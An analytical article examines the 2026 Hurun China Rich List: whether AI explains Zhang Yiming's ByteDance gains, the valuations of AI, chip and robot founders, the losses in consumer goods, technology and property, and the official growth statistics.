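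Investors may have added an AI premium to ByteDance's shares but not to Tencent's because they expected ByteDance to profit more from AI. ByteDance's Doubao has many more users than Tencent's Yuanbao, and ByteDance also has a leading video-generation model. The rise in the price of ByteDance's Doubao shares weakly supports this explanation.

Alternatively, ByteDance's 2025 valuation may have been out of date. The prices of unlisted shares can lag those of listed shares by months or years. Chinese stock markets rose by 40 to 50% in the year before Hurun's 2025 list, but Hurun valued ByteDance at only about $330 billion, when private investors were already buying shares at a valuation of around $400 billion. If $400 billion was the fairer value, ByteDance's rise to $495 billion was only 24%, and nearly half of the reported gain had happened before the 2025 list. ByteDance's price might also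 be slow to reflect the later fall in Tencent's share price.

Slow repricing fits ByteDance's low starting valuation well, but not the continued rise from late 2025 to July 2026, when Primavera's deal valued the company at $600 billion. A delayed response to the 2025 rally would not normally take the valuation so far beyond $400 billion while listed rivals were falling. Something specific to ByteDance probably raised its value too, and AI, its 30% revenue growth and the TikTok settlement are all good candidates. Doubao's fastest growth and the settlement both fell in the six months to March, so the timing of the price rises doesn't separate their effects.

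### How much of Hoogewerf's claim the accounts support

The best argument for Hoogewerf's claim is that without AI, ByteDance might have fallen below its earlier value of $330 billion. Douyin's shopping business was slowing, and investors were marking down other Chinese internet companies whose sales were steady. If ByteDance had fallen as far as Ma's fortune did, it would have been worth about $260 billion in September 2026, after allowing for the stronger yuan. AI could then explain a difference of $235 billion, well over the company's whole gain from $330 billion.

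Investors' response to the lower profit also supports his argument. ByteDance was preparing to spend more than a year's profit on infrastructure that might never pay for itself. If investors had thought this was a waste of money, they would probably have paid less for the shares. They paid more, which suggests that at least the buyers considered AI worth the cost.

But Tencent is a poor guide to what ByteDance would be worth without AI. ByteDance's overseas sales grew by nearly 50% in 2025, and TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) attributed much of the growth in the first half of 2026 to TikTok's advertising and shopping abroad. Even without Doubao, investors would have had good reason to value ByteDance more highly than a year before.

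AI had not raised ByteDance's profit by mid-2026, so any value it added had to come from profits that investors expected later. This supports the part of the claim about expectations, but the accounts do not support "almost all". Sales grew by 30%, mostly outside the AI business, and that growth alone could explain about 60% of the gain at Hurun's valuation. AI might still account for much of the rest, and for some of the growth in advertising.

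To justify the whole $165 billion, AI would have to bring in about $33 billion a year by 2030, plus enough to cover electricity and salaries. That $33 billion is eight times the AI revenue ByteDance reportedly had in 2026. Zhang reportedly told staff that ByteDance would not catch up with the leading AI companies until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Investors who want a return of 10% a year would need the $165 billion to grow to about $242 billion by 2030. At 12.4 times profit, AI would then have to add about $19 billion a year to ByteDance's profit, nearly half of what the whole company earned in 2025. It would also have to cover the depreciation on its chips and data centres, which is about $14 billion a year for the 2026 spending alone.

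## Other fortunes from AI models, chips and robots

ByteDance earns nearly all its money outside AI, so its valuation is a poor guide to what investors will pay for AI alone. Some other people on the list own companies that focus almost entirely on AI. By Hurun's count, AI is the main business of 10.4% of the people listed, or about 160. 凤凰网 reported that nobody on the 2019 list or earlier lists was mainly in AI.

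### Who counts as an AI entrepreneur

Hurun appears to sort people in two ways. It gives each person an industry, such as industrial products (18.5% of the list), consumer goods (9.7%), health (8.3%) or semiconductors (6.9%), and it also counts people by theme, such as AI, new energy (6.5%) or robotics (4.9%). Hurun could therefore count someone who makes AI chips under both semiconductors and AI. The shares for AI, semiconductors and robotics add up to 22% of the list, or about 340 people, but this total counts anyone with two of these labels twice. The number of people with at least one of the labels is between 160 and 340.

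Hoogewerf's own use of the labels varies. Hurun published his statement in full, and 新浪财经's *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (2026) reprinted it. He names the founder of the chipmaker MetaX among the new AI fortunes, but discusses the larger AI chipmaker Cambricon in a separate passage on "hard technology", together with memory-chip makers. He also gives robots their own passage, although he describes them there as AI with a physical body. The richest of the nearly 80 people in robotics is Wang Tao of the drone maker DJI, with 110 billion yuan. The group also includes the founder of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners.

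In January 2026 Hurun used a much narrower definition for its ranking of China's 50 most valuable AI companies. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* reported that the ranking excluded robotics firms, as well as ByteDance, because AI was not its core business, and the model developer DeepSeek, because it concentrated on fundamental research. Under those rules, neither Zhang nor DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have an AI fortune, yet in October Hoogewerf presented them as the leading examples of AI wealth.

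### From two new billionaires to 160 people

By contrast, Hurun's global rich list of March 2026 added 318 new Chinese billionaires but tied only two of them directly to AI: Yan Junjie of MiniMax, with $3.6 billion, and Liu Debing of Zhipu, with $1.2 billion. Both companies develop large language models, and Semafor's *China surpasses US as world's billionaire capital, report shows* (2026) also singled them out. According to China Speakers Bureau's summary of his view, Hoogewerf thought AI had been slow to create wealth in China.

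Much of the difference between two and 160 comes from how Hurun counted. The March figure covers only newcomers, while the October one includes everyone on the list whose main business is AI. The October list's cut-off was also lower than the global list's $1 billion.

Hurun must also have broadened what it counts as AI. In March it linked only 114 billionaires worldwide to AI companies. About 77% of the people on the October list were dollar billionaires, and if the same share holds for the AI group, it included about 123 dollar billionaires in Greater China alone. Chips explain some of the difference. The newsletter asiabits reported 18 new Chinese semiconductor billionaires in March, whom Hurun listed separately from the two in AI. MetaX's founder, Chen Weiliang, may have been one of the 18.

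But AI fortunes grew between the two lists. The global list valued fortunes on 15 January, before the memory-chip maker CXMT went public in July and the robot maker Unitree in August. Liu Debing's fortune rose about fivefold from January to September, to 39.5 billion yuan ($5.9 billion). Tang Jie, the other Zhipu founder on the China list, had 27.5 billion yuan. If his fortune grew at the same rate as Liu's, he had about $840 million in January and narrowly missed the global list.

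MiniMax was less successful. Yan's fortune in September was 22.5 billion yuan, or about $3.4 billion, slightly less than in January. He was new to the China list only because the previous edition came out before MiniMax went public.

These are the main AI, chip and robot founders whom Hurun and 巴 named, with their fortunes on 1 September 2026:

| Founder | Company | Main product | Fortune | Change since 2025 list |
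|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | AI models | 280 billion yuan | new |
| Chen Tianshi | Cambricon | AI chips | 205 billion yuan | +25 billion (14%) |
| Zhu Yiming | CXMT, GigaDevice | memory chips | 109 billion yuan | +97 billion (808%) |
| Wang Xingxing | Unitree | humanoid robots | 69.5 billion yuan | new |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | AI models | 47 billion yuan | +40 billion (544%) |
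| Liu Debing | Zhipu | AI models | 39.5 billion yuan | new |
| Chen Weiliang | MetaX | AI chips | 37.5 billion yuan | new |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu | AI models | 27.5 billion yuan | new |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | AI models | 22.5 billion yuan | new |

Together these nine people have about 838 billion yuan, a quarter more than Zhang has alone. Liang has two thirds of the combined wealth of the five who develop AI models.

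### DeepSeek and Moonshot: fortunes from private funding

DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlisted, so their founders' wealth depends on what a few investors agreed to pay for new shares. DeepSeek has barely tried to make money, so Hurun probably relied on a funding valuation of just over $50 billion rather than an earnings multiple.

Liang's 280 billion yuan is about $42 billion. If it all comes from DeepSeek, he owns 84% of the company at a valuation of $50 billion, or 70% at $60 billion. Some of it may come from High-Flyer, the investment fund he also founded. Either way, he owns a far larger share of his company than Zhang does of ByteDance, and each $10 billion change in DeepSeek's valuation could change his wealth by more than 45 billion yuan. Three other people from DeepSeek, Zheng Dawei, Li Huan and Chen Zhe, also joined the list. Each would need about 1.5% of the company to reach 5 billion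 yuan.

The Standard's *DeepSeek founder debuts on Hurun Global Rich List above OpenAI counterpart* reported that Hurun valued Liang's fortune at 33 billion yuan on a global list published soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. In October 2026, his fortune was more than eight times that estimate, and DeepSeek was still only partly commercial.

Yang Zhilin had about 7 billion yuan on the 2025 list and 47 billion a year later. At 33, he is the richest self-made person aged 35 or under on the list. Only six of the 59 people in that age group made their own money, and three of the six sell tea or coffee.

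DeepSeek develops AI but has no business like Douyin or TikTok, so we can use its valuation to roughly check Hoogewerf's claim about Zhang. By Hurun's figures, ByteDance's value rose by about $165 billion in a year. Even if its AI business had grown from worthless to as valuable as DeepSeek in that time, that would explain only about 30% of the rise.

Doubao, however, had 419 million monthly users in September to DeepSeek's 123 million. DeepSeek's valuation is a little over $400 per user, and at the same price Doubao would be worth about $170 billion, enough to explain the entire rise. That figure is probably too high, because investors are likely paying more for DeepSeek's research and models than for its app, whose audience was shrinking. ByteDance's AI business must also have been worth something in 2025, which would reduce its contribution to the year's gain. The comparison makes a large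 AI premium for ByteDance plausible, but it supports AI accounting for 30% of the rise nearly as well as 100%.

### Cambricon and the value of Chinese chips

Cambricon makes AI chips that Chinese companies can use in place of Nvidia's, and its market value has swung widely. Chen Tianshi and his brother Chen Yunji proposed designing AI chips in 2010, while they were researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cambricon listed in Shanghai in July 2020 and was worth more than 100 billion yuan on its first day. It kept losing money, and by April 2022 its shares had fallen more than 80% from their peak, according to 投资界's *41岁，他登顶江西首富* (2026). Its Siyuan 590 chip, which appeared in 2024, ran nearly all the main Chinese AI models, and the shares recovered. At the end of June 2026, Cambricon became the first company on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms, to be worth a trillion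 yuan.

Chen directly owns 28.32% of Cambricon. That stake was worth about 283 billion yuan at the June peak, slightly more than Liang's whole fortune on the October list. Two months later, Hurun estimated Chen's fortune at 205 billion yuan.

Chen made most of his fortune before the year in which Hoogewerf called AI the list's biggest source of growth. He gained 148 billion yuan on the 2025 list, according to City News Service, and 25 billion on the 2026 list. That 14% gain was much smaller than Zhang's 43%, although Cambricon depends on AI far more than ByteDance does. One reason may be that AI chip shares had already risen sharply by September 2025, while ByteDance's valuation was still catching up.

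Demand for AI only partly explains Cambricon's value. Hoogewerf attributed the success of Chinese AI chipmakers in January partly to tighter US export restrictions, which gave Chinese customers a reason to buy at home. If Washington let Nvidia sell more of its best chips in China, Cambricon could lose value even as spending on AI rose. ByteDance would probably benefit, since it buys such chips.

### Memory chips, optical modules and data centres

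Zhu Yiming founded two chip companies, GigaDevice and, in 2016, CXMT. *AI fuels Chinese tech executives' climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026) reports that his wealth grew from about 12 billion yuan to 109 billion in a year, which placed him 39th. After CXMT went public, its market capitalisation briefly reached 4 trillion yuan, more than Hurun's value for ByteDance. This made CXMT China's most valuable listed company, a position the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai had previously held for years.

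Yet Zhu has less than a sixth of Zhang's wealth. Even if his entire 109 billion yuan came from CXMT, it would be less than 3% of the company's peak value. A rich list counts only what individuals and families own, so it can leave out most of the value of a company whose founder has a small stake. Because Zhang owns a fifth of ByteDance, a rise in its value shows up far more on the list than an equal rise in CXMT's.

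CXMT's link with AI is also less direct than Cambricon's. Memory chips store the data a processor is working on, and phones and personal computers need many of them, as AI data centres do. Memory prices rose sharply in the summer of 2026. Hoogewerf called this a "supercycle", which suggests he expects it to last longer than the industry's usual booms. But memory makers have often responded to high prices by building more factories, and prices have then collapsed.

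Several other large gains went to people whose companies supply or run data centres. Wang Weixiu and his son Wang Xiaodong gained 82 billion yuan from Innolight, which makes optical modules. These turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel quickly between machines. In January, Hurun's global list had already put the elder Wang's fortune at $15 billion, six times what it was a year earlier. The Lin family of King Slide in Taiwan gained 104 billion yuan, or 335%, from the rails on which servers slide in and out of their racks. The fortune of Zhou Chaonan, whose company Range Intelligent runs data centres, rose 43% to 62 billion yuan, the same percentage increase as Zhang's.

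These suppliers earn money from AI sooner than the companies that develop it. ByteDance's spending on infrastructure, for example, is immediate revenue for its suppliers. Their gains are good evidence that companies were spending heavily on AI, but not that the spending will pay for itself, as ByteDance's shareholders have to believe. If the buyers decide it won't, the suppliers may lose orders quickly.

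A general rise in share prices explains little of these gains. In the year to 1 September, the main index in Shanghai rose by 2.7% and the one in Shenzhen by 8%, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell by 1%. Before the 2025 list, by contrast, rising share prices had increased the wealth of almost everyone on it.

### Unitree's first month on the stock market

Wang Xingxing, the 36-year-old founder of the humanoid robot maker Unitree, became richer than Zhu Yiming and then lost nearly half his fortune within a few weeks. On Unitree's first day of trading in August 2026, the company's value briefly reached 440 billion yuan and Wang's fortune passed 130 billion. By 1 September, his fortune had fallen to 69.5 billion.

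From the peak figures, Wang owns roughly 30% of Unitree:

130 billion ÷ 440 billion = 29.5%

If his stake stayed the same, the company was worth about 235 billion yuan on 1 September, 47% below its peak. Its prospects had probably not worsened that much in less than a month.

The prices of newly listed shares often swing like this because few of the shares are for sale. On the STAR Market, where Unitree listed, founders who control their companies generally can't sell for three years, and daily price moves have no limit for the first five trading days. Eager buyers also compete for a small number of shares in ByteDance's secondary sales, but ByteDance's price changes too rarely to show such swings.

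Hurun's choice of date therefore had a large effect on Wang's entry. He ranked 78th, but with 130 billion yuan he would have ranked between 20th and 38th, and the list's combined wealth would have risen by another 60 billion yuan, or 3% of the total increase.

Other robot founders joined the list, including Deng Taihua of Agibot, Zhou Yong of Linkerbot and 34-year-old Gao Jiyang of Galaxea. Suppliers may also profit from robots. The Yuan family, which owns the components maker Dongshan Precision, gained 73 billion yuan, an increase that has been attributed to the company's robotics business.

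### The ten largest gainers

Hurun credits the ten people who gained the most, including newcomers, with 56% of the list's 2.1 trillion yuan increase, or about 1.18 trillion yuan. Some reports instead put their combined gain at "over 900 billion" yuan, which would normally mean about 43 to 48% of the increase.

凤凰网科技 applied both the 56% and the 900 billion to the same ten people, which can't be right. 凤凰网 gave the two figures in separate sentences and mentioned newcomers only with the 56%. The figures make sense if the 900 billion covers only people who were already on the 2025 list.

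The known gains support this reading. Liang counts as a newcomer with a gain of 280 billion yuan, because he was not on the 2025 China list. Without him, the other nine gained about 896 billion:

1,176 billion − 280 billion = 896 billion

If the list leaves out newcomers, someone else takes Liang's place. The Yuan family's 73 billion was among the ten largest gains, so the tenth-largest can't have been more than that. Adding it brings the total to at most about 970 billion, which fits "over 900 billion". Hurun's ranking of gainers also seems to leave out newcomers, since it puts Zhang first and the Lin family third, while including Liang would put him first and Zhang second.

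The 56% is the ten's share of the net increase, after subtracting everyone else's losses, not their share of all the money that people on the list gained. If ten people gained 10 billion yuan between them and everybody else lost 9 billion, the total would rise by 1 billion, and the ten would account for 1,000% of the increase.

Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi, Zhong Shanshan and Tencent's Ma Huateng alone lost 396 billion yuan between them on the 2026 list. Total gains must therefore have been at least 2.5 trillion yuan, and the ten had no more than 47% of them. The ten's share was probably much lower, because more than 900 people's wealth fell or stayed the same.

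Hoogewerf said that these gains came mainly from AI and semiconductors. That is fair if Zhang belongs in the AI group. But Liang's 280 billion yuan is almost a quarter of the total for the ten, and some of it probably dates from before September 2025. The second-largest gain among people already on the list, 112 billion yuan, came from Hengli's shipbuilding.

Liu also reported that, according to Hurun, half of the top ten and 60% of the top 100 make their money from semiconductors, AI, robotics, new energy and similar sectors. This group is much wider than AI and presumably includes Robin Zeng, whose fortune comes from batteries.

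### Shenzhen passes Shanghai and Beijing

Shenzhen had more people on the 2026 list than any other city, for the first time. It had 177, up 30 from 2025, while Shanghai had 161, up nine, and Beijing had 140, down six. Shenzhen's gain was nearly a third of the list's total increase of 95. Hurun attributed Shenzhen's gain mainly to the city's concentration of semiconductor, AI and robotics companies and to a recovery in mainland technology shares.

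AI developers can't have contributed much to Shenzhen's rise. In Hurun's January ranking of 50 AI companies, 19 were based in Beijing, 14 in Shanghai and only six in Shenzhen. ByteDance, Cambricon, Zhipu and Moonshot are all Beijing companies, yet Beijing's number fell. Shenzhen is strongest in electronics, and Hoogewerf credited DJI with helping to produce many of the city's robotics entrepreneurs. The city's rise is better evidence of a boom in hardware, some of which goes into AI.

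In January, well before the summer listings, Hurun's global list ranked Shenzhen second in the world for billionaires, with 132, behind New York but ahead of Shanghai and Beijing, according to China Speakers Bureau.

### Share prices after 1 September

Hurun believed that AI fortunes grew considerably between 1 September and the list's publication on 27 October, but Cambricon's value fell. Hoogewerf put the company's value at nearly $100 billion, or about 670 billion yuan, and Chen's listed fortune implies about 720 billion if it consists only of his direct stake. By 31 October Cambricon was worth a little over 550 billion, 18 to 24% less than those two figures, and Chen's stake nearly 160 billion. Among the list's September valuations, that would have ranked him around 18th instead of tenth.

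Companies that develop models may have done better than chipmakers. On the day of publication, Zhipu's shares rose 9% while the STAR 50, an index of the largest companies on the STAR Market, fell 4%, according to a market headline beside 每日经济新闻's *2026胡润百富榜* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it shows that investors did not treat all AI companies alike.

AI shares then fell sharply in the United States. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026) that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November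 level.

Chinese shares don't always follow American ones, and export controls can make them move in opposite directions. But by the end of October, Cambricon's shares had already fallen about as much as those of American chip companies fell in two months. A 25% fall from September's prices would cost the seven founders in the table with listed companies a total of about 128 billion yuan, equal to 6% of the whole list's net increase. Chen had lost about 45 billion yuan by late October.

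Unlisted companies may have lost value too, even though their valuations don't show it. Liang's and Yang's fortunes can stay the same on paper until DeepSeek and Moonshot next raise money. ByteDance's November buyback used the price set in September, before the sell-off, so it doesn't show how much the fall in AI shares affected what other investors would pay for the company.

Hoogewerf expects China to have three people with a trillion yuan each within five years, and named Liang and Chen among those who could top the list in future. For Chen's stake to be worth a trillion yuan, Cambricon would have to be worth about 3.5 trillion, more than six times its value at the end of October. Zhang would need ByteDance to be worth about 4.9 trillion, about 50% more than Hurun's valuation.

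## The fortunes that shrank

In the 2026 count, 911 people lost money or stayed level, including 167 who dropped off the list, and 785 gained, including 263 newcomers. Of the 1,266 people on the list in both years, 522 got richer and 744, or 59%, did not. In 2025, according to the counts Xu reported, about 22% of those who stayed on the list did not get richer, and 38 people dropped off.

The number of people who lost money is somewhat below 911, because Hurun counts unchanged fortunes together with falling ones. A fortune may be listed as unchanged because an estimator had no new information about an unlisted company and repeated last year's figure.

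### How the total rose anyway

The list's combined wealth still grew by 2.1 trillion yuan, partly because of who joined and who left. That growth includes each newcomer's entire fortune, even wealth they already had the year before. The 263 newcomers added at least 1.8 trillion yuan, counting the seven best-known at their published values and the rest at the 5 billion minimum. The 167 people who dropped off removed at least 835 billion, although many may still have 4 billion or more each.

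If the newcomers and the drop-outs were both near those minimums, replacing one group with the other raised the total by about 1 trillion yuan, and the people who stayed gained about 1.1 trillion. The ten biggest gainers made over 900 billion of that. The combined wealth of the other 1,250 or so would then have risen by less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the drop-outs' real wealth in 2025 is unknown, but it shows how the total could grow by 7% while most people on the list got no richer.

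Hurun attributed the departures mainly to falling share prices and said property and consumer businesses had the highest proportion of drop-outs, 巴 reported. Consumer goods, which Hurun counts separately from food and drink, fell from 10.3% of the people on the list to 9.7%, but because the list grew, both percentages equal about 148 people. The industry's share of the wealth fell by 1.7 percentage points, which is a much clearer sign of decline.

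### Water, energy drinks and Labubu

Zhong Shanshan lost 120 billion yuan, the largest loss in consumer goods. Hurun blamed the vaccine maker Wantai, but Wantai is too small to explain a loss of that size. According to 凤凰网, Zhong owns about 71% of the company, whose value fell from 56.8 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 35 billion in early September 2026. That drop reduced the value of his stake by about 15 billion yuan. Even if Wantai had become worthless in 2026, he would have lost only about 40 billion.

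Most of the loss must have come from Nongfu Spring. Hurun estimated that Nongfu provided about 80% of his wealth in 2025, as Shi reported in *Hurun rich list mirrors nation's innovative forte* (2025), and gave the same proportion in 2026:

2025: 530 billion yuan × 80% = 424 billion  
2026: 410 billion yuan × 80% = 328 billion

The difference is 96 billion yuan, four-fifths of his total loss. The 80% is a rounded figure, but it is consistent with the fall in Nongfu's market capitalisation from a peak of HK$550 billion in 2025 to about HK$445 billion, given that Zhong owns 84% of the company. About 20 billion yuan of his loss came from the exchange rate, because Nongfu's shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, which follow the US dollar, and the yuan had strengthened. Hurun may have singled out Wantai because its shares fell by a much larger percentage.

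Nongfu's revenue rose 16% to 29.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and its profit rose 16.6%. Sales of tea drinks grew 30%, and they overtook bottled water as the company's largest source of sales. But investors were paying about 30% less for each yuan of Nongfu's profit than at the 2025 peak.

Something similar happened to Eastroc, which makes energy drinks. Lin Muqin and his son Lin Yupeng lost 43 billion yuan, which left them with 48 billion, and fell 83 places. The company's mainland shares had lost nearly half their value since January, although first-half profit rose 20.7%, Yicai reported. That was slower growth than in previous years, and investors had probably priced the shares for more.

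Wang Ning's family fortune fell by 94.5 billion yuan, to about 87.5 billion, after the craze faded for Labubu, the toy monster sold by his company Pop Mart. This loss is harder to attribute to a change in shareholders' mood, because their pessimism turned out to be justified. They had already marked the company down by 1 September, and on the day Hurun published the list, Pop Mart announced that its third-quarter revenue was 45% to 50% lower than a year earlier.

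Qin Yinglin and Qian Ying, the couple behind the pig-farming company Muyuan, lost 32.5 billion yuan because of low pork prices, leaving them with 155 billion. Pork prices depend heavily on how many pigs farmers have raised, so the loss is weak evidence that Chinese consumers were spending less. The fortune of Wang Junlin, of the liquor maker Langjiu, fell 18% to 48.5 billion during an industry-wide slump. Pang Kang, of the soy-sauce company Haitian, lost 12 billion. Yan Bin, who sells Red Bull in China, had the only food and drink fortune in Yicai's account that grew, and it grew only slightly.

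Colin Huang of PDD, which owns Pinduoduo, lost 112 billion yuan and fell to 11th with 202 billion. He is classed among the consumer losers, but PDD is an online marketplace and could just as well count as technology. Its shares trade in New York, so the stronger yuan explains about 13 billion of his loss.

Some newer consumer businesses have done well. Hoogewerf said the founders of the tea chains Chagee and Heytea, the coffee chain Manner and the jeweller Laopu Gold had become dollar billionaires within the past two years.

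### Lei Jun and the technology losers

Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, which makes phones, electric cars and household electronics, had the largest loss on the list: 157 billion yuan, about half his fortune. Fortune magazine reported his remaining wealth as $25.1 billion, or roughly 168 billion yuan. A year earlier he had been the list's biggest gainer, adding 196 billion yuan thanks to the success of Xiaomi's cars and its more expensive phones.

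凤凰网 argues that Lei, Zhong and Tencent's Ma Huateng lost money because share prices fell, and that none of their companies had suffered a serious setback in sales or profit. It cites Nongfu's accounts as evidence, but not Xiaomi's. Xiaomi needs memory chips for every phone it makes, so the rise in chip prices that enriched Zhu Yiming of CXMT probably increased its costs. If so, the AI boom's demand for memory made Zhu richer partly at Lei's expense.

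Lei, Ma, Huang and Ding Lei of NetEase together lost about 433 billion yuan. Published losses for seven food, drink, farming and toy fortunes, from Zhong's down to Langjiu's, total about 327 billion. If Huang is counted in the consumer group instead, the technology losses fall to 321 billion and the consumer losses rise to 439 billion. Either way, technology founders bore a large part of the losses, which does not fit Hoogewerf's "two-speed economy" well. Robin Li also fell out of the top 100, although his company, Baidu, has an AI business.

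### Property after Evergrande

Mainland property developers made up about 30 of Hurun's top 100 in 2017 and 2018. In 2025 only one remained, Wu Yajun of Longfor, according to 虎嗅网. In 2026, for the first time, there were none. Hong Kong's landlord families now hold the only property fortunes near the top. Li Ka-shing, for example, ranked ninth in 2025, City News Service reported.

Property was also a common route to first place. Toh (2016) reported in *Jack Ma Is Still Not China's Richest Man* that Wang Jianlin, chairman of the property group Wanda, led the 2016 list with $32.1 billion. The biggest riser that year was Yao Zhenhua of Baoneng, whose wealth grew 820% to $17.2 billion while he was trying to take over Vanke, then China's largest developer. A year later, Xu Jiayin of Evergrande was first with 290 billion yuan.

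Developers got rich this quickly by borrowing to buy land and selling homes fast enough to buy more. If a developer has land and buildings worth 100 billion yuan and owes 80 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth 20 billion. A 10% rise in property prices adds 10 billion to that stake, a gain of 50%, but a 20% fall wipes it out because the developer still owes 80 billion.

The government then restricted how much developers with large debts could borrow. Companies that had relied on new loans to repay old ones now had to repay them from sales, and sales were falling. On the 2021 list, Xu dropped from fifth to 70th, and for the first time nobody from property was in the top ten, according to Fortune (2021). Police detained him in September 2023. Hurun still estimated his wealth at 10 billion yuan in 2025 and ranked him 718th. That estimate was a cautious book value for shares that 凤凰网 called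 "shadow wealth". In August 2026 a court in Shenzhen sentenced Xu to life in prison and confiscated all his property.

Xu had therefore lost 280 of his 290 billion yuan before the year that the 2026 list covers. The property industry's decline also came mostly before then, as it fell from about 30 places in the top 100 to one by 2025 and none in 2026. Many of its losses date from years when the whole list was shrinking. In 2022 the list's combined wealth fell by 18%, which Hong Kong Free Press (2022) attributed partly to the property crisis and partly to pandemic restrictions. Because those losses came earlier, setting them against Zhang's 2026 gain would wrongly suggest that money had moved from housing to AI within a year.

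Property was still in trouble in 2026. In January, the Chinese arm of the rating agency S&P expected sales of new homes to keep falling (*顶层设计明晰，房企直面转型攻坚战*, 2026). More than half of the typical developers it examined did not have enough cash flow of their own to cover debt due within a year, and some parent companies had run out of cash. Vanke had already asked bondholders for more time. Developers' investment fell 19.2% in the first seven months of the year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Real Estate Development from January to July 2026* (2026).

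These problems could reduce the list's total only a little, because few large property fortunes were left. Property accounted for 6.4% of the people on the 2025 list, or about 92. Hurun reported that the sector's share of both people and wealth fell again in 2026.

Eighteen people have topped the list in its 28 years. At least three of them have since dropped off it: Xu, Huang Guangyu of the electrical retailer Gome, and Li Hejun of the solar panel maker Hanergy. Being in a new industry did not protect Li. Yao, Zhang Jindong of the retailer Suning and Lu Zhiqiang of the conglomerate Oceanwide have also dropped off. 巴 blames heavy borrowing, overexpansion, industry cycles and poor management, all of which also occur outside property.

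### Ships and air conditioners

Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei of Hengli, who made their first fortune in textiles and chemicals, gained 112 billion yuan, according to Hurun's release. They now have 302 billion, so they must have had 190 billion in 2025, and their wealth rose by 59%. Yicai mistook the gain for the starting point when it reported that their wealth had almost tripled from 112 billion.

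Eight years ago Hengli paid 820 million yuan for control of Songfa, a company listed on the mainland. Four years ago it entered shipbuilding by buying shipyards during an industry slump, and expanded them to build very large oil tankers. It then used Songfa to put the shipbuilding business on the stock market without a new listing. Orders grew, and Songfa's market capitalisation at one point passed 200 billion yuan. Hoogewerf said no other result on the list had surprised him more.

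Other makers of heavy equipment gained as well. Ren Yuanlin of Yangzijiang Shipbuilding became 68% richer, and the wealth of Sun Weijie, whose company Jereh makes machinery for oil and gas fields, rose 141%. The He family, which owns the air-conditioner and appliance maker Midea, gained 32 billion yuan (about 12%) and rose three places to fifth with 310 billion. 凤凰网 attributed this to steady results, growing sales to other businesses, and the company's share listings in Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

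These cases fit badly with the idea that traditional manufacturing lost. Hoogewerf avoids this problem by calling Hengli a "high-end equipment" company, but if old manufacturers count as new whenever they succeed, the idea becomes almost impossible to disprove. Industrial products are the largest category on the list, and their share rose from 16.5% to 18.5%. That is about 46 more people, nearly half of the list's total growth. Much of the category's growth came from makers of parts for electronics, cars and robots, so some of it does belong to the newer industries.

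Hoogewerf also distinguished companies that sell abroad from those that don't. About a third of the people on the list export. This distinction explains Hengli's tankers better than a split between old and new industries does. It fits ByteDance, whose sales grew fastest overseas, and Nongfu, which depends on Chinese customers. But Pop Mart, Xiaomi and PDD all have large businesses abroad, and their founders had three of the five largest losses mentioned here.

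### Was 2026 a correction?

Hoogewerf said the big losers had not really fallen to a low level. According to 凤凰网科技, he saw the losses as a rational correction after their fortunes rose very steeply in 2025. His explanation can be checked against several 2024 fortunes, reconstructed in billions of yuan from published gains and losses, with Zhang included for comparison.

| Founder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change over two years |
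|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong Shanshan | 340 | 530 | 410 | +21% |
| Ma Huateng | 315 | 465 | 346 | +10% |
| Lei Jun | about 130 | about 325 | about 168 | about +30% |
| Wang Ning | 26–30 | 182 | 87.5 | roughly tripled |
| Zhang Yiming | 350 | 470 | 670 | +91% |

All four men who lost money were still richer than in 2024, as they would have to be if Hoogewerf's explanation is right. Each had lost between 60% and 80% of what he gained in 2025. Anyone who gains that much in one year is likely to do worse the next, because part of such a rise is usually due to luck or enthusiasm that doesn't last.

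But Hong Kong's Hang Seng index rose about 41% over the same two years, gaining 42% before the 2025 list and then losing 1%. Nongfu, Tencent and Xiaomi are all listed in Hong Kong, and their founders' fortunes grew by less than the index. A pure correction would have brought those fortunes roughly back into line with the market, so investors seem to have lowered their expectations for these companies as well.

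The choice of 2024 also helps Hoogewerf's case, because it was a low point for the whole list. NextShark's *Tech titans dominate China’s shrinking ultra-rich list* attributed this to a difficult year for the economy and stock markets. Zhong's fortune was unusually low because some consumers had accused Nongfu of using unpatriotic bottle designs, and the backlash had reduced the company's value by billions, ABC News reported. His fortune in 2026 was hardly larger in dollars than in 2021. It was smaller in yuan than in 2022, when he had 455 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *财富一年缩水1200亿！钟睒睒从首富滑落至第二* (2026).

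The correction argument is weakest for property, where fortunes had been disappearing for years and there was no steep rise in 2025 to reverse. It also only partly explains the fall in Wang Ning's fortune. He is far richer than in 2024, but his company's sales have fallen by almost half, and his fortune may fall further.

Lei went from the biggest gainer to the biggest loser in a single year. If large gains tend to reverse, people who gained in 2026 could also lose wealth, including Zhang, the biggest gainer on the new list. A fall in his wealth would probably take longer to appear because ByteDance is unlisted.

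## Official statistics on growth and inequality

China's economy grew 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. Over the same period, high-technology manufacturing grew 14.3% and investment in property fell 20.6%. These gaps partly support Hoogewerf's description of "a two-speed economy", but the winners and losers in the official figures don't quite match those in the rich list.

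中国网 published the National Bureau of Statistics' full release for January to September as *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). The October figures come from the bureau (国家统计局, 2026).

| Change from a year earlier | January–September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | +5.3% | +4.8% |
| High-technology manufacturing | +14.3% | +17.6% |
| Industrial robots produced | +29.1% | +26.0% |
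| Exports, in yuan | +16.4% | +28.7% |
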